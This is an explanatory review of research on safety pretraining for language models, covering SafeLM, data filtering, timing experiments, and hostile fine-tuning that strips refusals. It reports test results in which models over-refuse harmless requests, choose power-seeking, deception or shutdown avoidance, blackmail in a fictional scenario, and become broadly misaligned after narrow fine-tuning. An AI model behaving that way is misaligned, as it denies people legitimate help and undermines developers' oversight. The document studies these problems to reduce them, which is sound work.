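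The tag isn't one of these steps. SafeBeam requires tags in the training data. If the safety-pretrained model in the main results was trained with them, the matching score of 23.0% suggests that the tag added little until SafeBeam used it.

A separate test compared a model that saw tags in pretraining with one that saw them only in fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model with early tags and about 30% against the other. The test doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the model with early tags certainly saw far more tagged text. It also seems to have been trained on the rephrased text, refusals and moral lessons, since its 8% matches the score of the complete system with SafeBeam, while the other model had standard pretraining. Sam and colleagues later varied the timing while keeping the data fixed.

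General ability changed little. The average over nine tests was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with all the new datasets, but some of the tests were too hard to be very informative. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing would give 25%, the scores were 27.4% and 28.8%. The score on school mathematics fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

Maini and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics and found the safety-pretrained model more helpful than the standard one. In their introduction, however, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

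### Why deleting bad text might backfire

Training on only the safest text raised attack success by five points. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. A likely reason is that safety tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests reliably only if the model can tell which ones are harmful. Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, had already found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising it.

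Five points is not a large difference, and the paper doesn't estimate how much scores vary between training runs. The test also came after the benign fine-tuning, so the filtered model may have started out safer and then lost more of its safety.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) gives better evidence for the recognition argument. Li and colleagues pretrained models with about one billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web corpus, mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. More toxic data made the base models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to separate from other concepts in their internal activations. Shifting the activations away from toxicity during generation then gave models trained on some toxic text a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. The toxic data helped only in combination with this correction,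 much as the harmfulness tag depends on SafeBeam.

Deletion worked well in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which removed text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned much less about the subject and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had generally failed within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

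These findings are compatible, because *Deep Ignorance* removed knowledge, while the SafeLM filter was meant to change behaviour. Any model that writes fluently can put together an insult from ordinary words, but making a pathogen more dangerous takes specialised facts that a model can't easily work out if it has never read them. Rephrasing would be a poor choice for such facts, since it is meant to preserve information.

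Deleting harmful text doesn't always make a model safe. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. *Beyond Safe Data* adds that models may combine harmless-looking pieces of knowledge into unsafe behaviour.

### Reception

Roger Dearnaley (2025) welcomed the paper in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dearnaley, who had also written *How to Control an LLM's Behavior*, had considered this approach a major advance ever since the 2023 paper and was "absolutely delighted" to see another paper on it. In the post's title, Dearnaley asked whether inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers chose, was now solved. Dearnaley had softened the title after a reader objected to a stronger version.

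Like Korbak and colleagues, Dearnaley argues that reinforcement learning rewards a model for exploiting mistakes in its ratings, and considers this too dangerous for very capable models. With next-token training instead, alignment would mostly consist of choosing and writing good data. One reader replied that developers may need reinforcement learning to build very capable systems at all, in which case they couldn't avoid it. Another asked how SafeBeam would handle a plan that nobody had thought of, which would resemble neither the tagged nor the untagged training text. Dearnaley answered that more capable models generally extrapolate better, but not perfectly, and that they should treat very unfamiliar actions as harmful by default.

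The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who analyzed the results. The commenter calculated that safety pretraining without SafeBeam reduced attack success in base models from 44.1% to 28.8%, about 1.5-fold, while ordinary safety tuning reduced it to 1.6%, about 28-fold. After the mathematics training, the standard model's rate returned to 88% of its original level, and the safety-pretrained model's to 80% of its own. The commenter concluded that SafeLM did better at the end mostly because it had started lower, and that the gains didn't justify the effort and computing power.

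In reply, Dearnaley accepted that conclusion about the starting level and called the paper's wording debatable, but still found the results exciting because safety pretraining had the lowest attack success at every stage. All three rows of results are for models that received safety fine-tuning. The second row is safety pretraining without SafeBeam, and the third is safety pretraining with it. Dearnaley misread the rows as standard pretraining, safety fine-tuning and safety pretraining, and so mistook the effect of SafeBeam for an advantage of pretraining over fine-tuning.

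The 28-fold figure is also limited because it describes the model before the mathematics training. After that training, the standard model's rate was only about 1.1 times lower than at the start, while safety pretraining without SafeBeam still gave a 1.7-fold advantage over standard pretraining. Comparisons between stages are rough because the base models had to complete text and the later models had to answer requests.

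## 2026: later tests of what lasts, and the move to text about AI

SafeLM's training data included rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start of pretraining, so its results couldn't show whether starting that early mattered. Sam and colleagues, all of whom had worked on SafeLM, tested this in January 2026 by varying when the safety data was introduced.

### When to start

They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model was trained on SafeLM's full mix throughout. Two others got only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, then the full mix, and a fourth got only safe text throughout. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate.

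| Test | Ordinary generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After school mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Automatically optimised attack prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary generation. This weakness appeared before any fine-tuning, whereas Maini and colleagues had seen a similar effect only after benign fine-tuning.

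SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies on the model's own estimate of whether a text is harmful. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, and it separated safe from unsafe web pages best when the tags had been in the data from the beginning. For ordinary generation, they hypothesize that a model should first learn general language and facts, so that safety training can build on them.

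The abstract recommends starting at 20% to 60% and says the benefit is clearest after benign fine-tuning. But on that test, which comes closest to measuring durability, the best start was about 20%, and according to the chart's caption, starting at 0% also helped. Starting early didn't reduce general ability. The average over seven tests was 37.2% with a start at 0% and 36.1% with safe text only.

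Timing and quantity varied together in this experiment. The model that started at 0% trained on the full mix for 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60% for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. That result shows that more safety data is not always better, but a best amount somewhere in the middle would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect.

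The experiment also varied only when the safety data was introduced. Every model that received the data kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so the experiment didn't test whether the effects of early safety data last without repetition. The reported error ranges come from sampling answers several times and don't measure how much the results would differ in a second pretraining run.

### Documents about AI behaving well

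Tice and colleagues, also writing in January, cite both forerunners as earlier work on putting human preferences into pretraining. Their method adds ordinary-looking documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. It needs no markers, tags or special way of generating text. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

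For comparison, the researchers trained one model on unaltered data and another on data filtered with a list of terms about AI and threatening machines. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. All the models answered questions that offered two actions, one of which would help an AI system gain power, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose that action.

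| Training data | Base model | After post-training | With a prompt asking for good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good examples in the last 1% only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The prompt in the last column told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

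Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, but the 2,671 questions behind these figures were close to the training data. For each one, Tice and colleagues had generated an average of about 2,800 documents showing the good choice in a similar situation. They also held out 1,503 questions with no matching documents, and on those the rate fell from 40% to 6% with good examples and to 22% with filtering. The models had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular questions, though the held-out questions covered the same kinds of risk in the same format.

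Documents that resembled the test less closely did much worse. In one variant, the researchers rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI companion, such as a cheerful and loyal one for Huckleberry Finn. They suggest that the main documents may have done better chiefly because they resembled the test, and they also point out that most of a novel's text is plot and scenery.

The lead survived post-training, which supports the second meaning of durability. With the prompt, the model trained on good examples throughout chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Post-training without the prompt raised the treated model's rate from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the post-training data, which mainly covered misuse and toxic language, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those behaviours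 might have narrowed the gap, but they did not test this.

These results give less support for starting early. The model that got good examples only in the last 1% of training saw a tenth as many as the model that got them throughout. After post-training, it was still within about two percentage points of that model, and matched it when given the prompt. Midtraining alone did worse than either, which is hard to explain by timing. Late insertion is also practical, because a developer can try it on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

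Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly throughout training raised the base model's rate of bad behaviour from 45% to 51%. But after post-training with the prompt, that model's rate was 21%, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. When such documents were added only in the last 1% of training, the rate after post-training was 43%. Early exposure to bad behaviour evidently didn't make it permanent, and may even have made it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues' work on toxic data would predict.

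Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on about 730 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. The rates stayed close to their post-training levels, and the models showed no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues had described. This was true of the ordinary models too, so the lead lasted, but the experiment gives no reason to think early training protected it. SafeLM's refusals had eroded after much less fine-tuning, but refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour from choosing between two printed options, and one may wear off faster than the other.

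The method didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All the models became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others.

Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when good examples were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but they ran each condition only once, so they could not tell how much of it was due to chance.

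The two-choice questions are also a limited test of behaviour. They measure which action a model prefers when given the alternatives. A model could answer them well but behave differently during a long task with tools, where nobody points out that there is a decision to make. Models of this size can't carry out such tasks well enough to be tested on them. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which the leading laboratories use heavily.

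### SafeLM under hostile fine-tuning

In June, *Beyond Safe Data*, by a team at Tsinghua University, tested how SafeLM holds up when someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples, which neither January study had done. The team compared SafeLM with an ordinary model that had received safety tuning and with a model trained by their own method, all with 1.7 billion parameters. At first, all three refused nearly every direct harmful request. After the harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate was above 75% for both SafeLM and the ordinary model. SafeBeam lowered SafeLM's rate a little, but it was still above 60%. On this evidence, safety pretraining like SafeLM's does not withstand deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples.

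The Tsinghua team blame part of SafeLM's weakness on the random placement of its harmfulness tags. A tag can come before the harmful sentence it is meant to mark, so it doesn't teach the model to judge what it has just read, and the tags do little without SafeBeam. This objection is fair if the tag is meant as a judgment of the preceding text. But random placement may have one advantage, since seeing tags early in harmful passages could teach the model to predict whether a passage will become harmful.

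Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a judgment at regular intervals:

1. Divide each document into segments of up to about 100 words, without splitting sentences where possible.
2. Have a small classifier label each segment safe or unsafe, and name the type of harm if it is unsafe.
3. Put the label straight after the segment. After an unsafe one, add the token that ends a text, so that the model learns to stop there.
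4. Use the same format in post-training, so that the assistant keeps checking its own answers.

Regular judgments made prompt attacks much less successful. Under the hardest attack, a model that learned the judgments in both pretraining and post-training complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with 18% for a model that learned them only in post-training. But a model that learned them only in pretraining complied with 65%, about the same as a model that never learned them (64%). Pretraining helped only when post-training continued the same habit, so durability in the second sense depends on the kind of post-training.

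The team also argue that making training data safe isn't enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They built a small artificial world of invented drugs and effects, where it was acceptable to ask what a drug does but not how to cause a harmful effect. After benign fine-tuning, a model that had never seen an answer to the second kind of question still gave one in 43% of cases. Rewriting those answers as warnings raised the rate to 62%, while regular judgments lowered it to 2%. The rewriting used a fixed template that kept the dangerous fact in the text, so it was much cruder than SafeLM's rephrasing.

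The new method's success against hostile fine-tuning depended on the assumption that a company controls the fine-tuning and can mix about 30 examples from the model's original post-training into a customer's data. All the models got these examples, but only the new method also changed the prompt format to start the model's self-checking. With both measures, attacks succeeded 0% of the time after benign fine-tuning and 7% after hostile fine-tuning. Without them, the figures were 21% and 79.5%. When users control the fine-tuning, as they do with any openly released model, the method fails about as badly as SafeLM.

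### Values last longer than refusals

In August 2026, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. A language model then wrote first-person comments judging about 10% of the pretraining documents by these principles. Half of these documents, by length, were harmful and half were harmless. The comments average 53 tokens and follow a special token that later introduces the assistant's answers in post-training. The aim is for the model being trained to learn the future assistant's character while it is still learning language.

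One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another was trained on them only in midtraining. Both models got the same comments and the same other text, which removed the difference in quantity that complicated Sam and colleagues' results. The match isn't perfect, because the midtraining version needed nearly three times as many training steps in its final stage as an ordinary model.

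Starting the comments early helped with values. On moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted, the model with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with comments only in midtraining, which did no better than an ordinary model. The model with comments throughout also scored 14 points higher on the hardest questions about the constitution. The model with comments only in midtraining resisted harmful requests just as well or slightly better.

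This is the strongest evidence so far that early training beats late training on the same signal, and it seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' success with late insertion. The difference may come from the tests. Tice and colleagues asked about situations much like those in their documents, and late training may be enough for that, while applying principles to unfamiliar dilemmas may take longer exposure. The advantage was also only about 4 points in a smaller model, which had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with scale, but two sizes with one run each are weak evidence of a trend.

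As in the Tsinghua experiments, the benefit depended on post-training. The improvement on the dilemmas appeared when the post-training answers were written in the same character as the comments, but largely disappeared with ordinary answers to the same prompts.

Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Performance on values fell in every model, but those taught from the start kept their lead. Refusals weakened in every model. Direct harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and early training gave no clear protection. Editing the models' internals to disable refusals also removed resistance to harmful requests but left the lead on values. So the third meaning of durability seems to hold for values, at least as a lead over other models, but not for refusals, which SafeLM's original tests measured.

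Adding only 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data brought the success rate back to about 2% in every model, including the ordinary one. A company that controls fine-tuning can therefore protect refusals without special pretraining, but it can't make users of an openly released model add safety examples.

Minder and colleagues also found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 17% for variants of their own method at the same model size, though it resisted attacks better than those variants. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3% of harmless prompts, but attacks succeeded more often. About half of the over-refusal therefore came from SafeLM's post-training, as did some of its apparent safety. The Tsinghua team also saw SafeLM refuse a harmless request, for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, on the grounds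 that the style was culturally inappropriate.

Both teams compared SafeLM with rival models trained on 100 billion tokens. SafeLM was trained on a different mix of text and far more of it, though the teams' estimates differ. The Tsinghua team put it at six times as much, and Minder and colleagues put it at ten. These comparisons are useful for finding SafeLM's weaknesses, but they can't show which pretraining method is best.

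Minder and colleagues used SafeLM's classifier to choose harmful documents, then had a stronger model check 975 that the classifier had given the worst score. The stronger model judged that only 2.7% deserved that score and that 61% were harmless, including safety data sheets and source code. These documents came from a different collection of web text, but if the classifier was as inaccurate on SafeLM's own data, many of the harmfulness tags marked harmless pages.

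In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test of Anthropic's own models from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories of AI systems behaving well. They used the documents after pretraining but before chat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that such gains lasted through the reinforcement learning.
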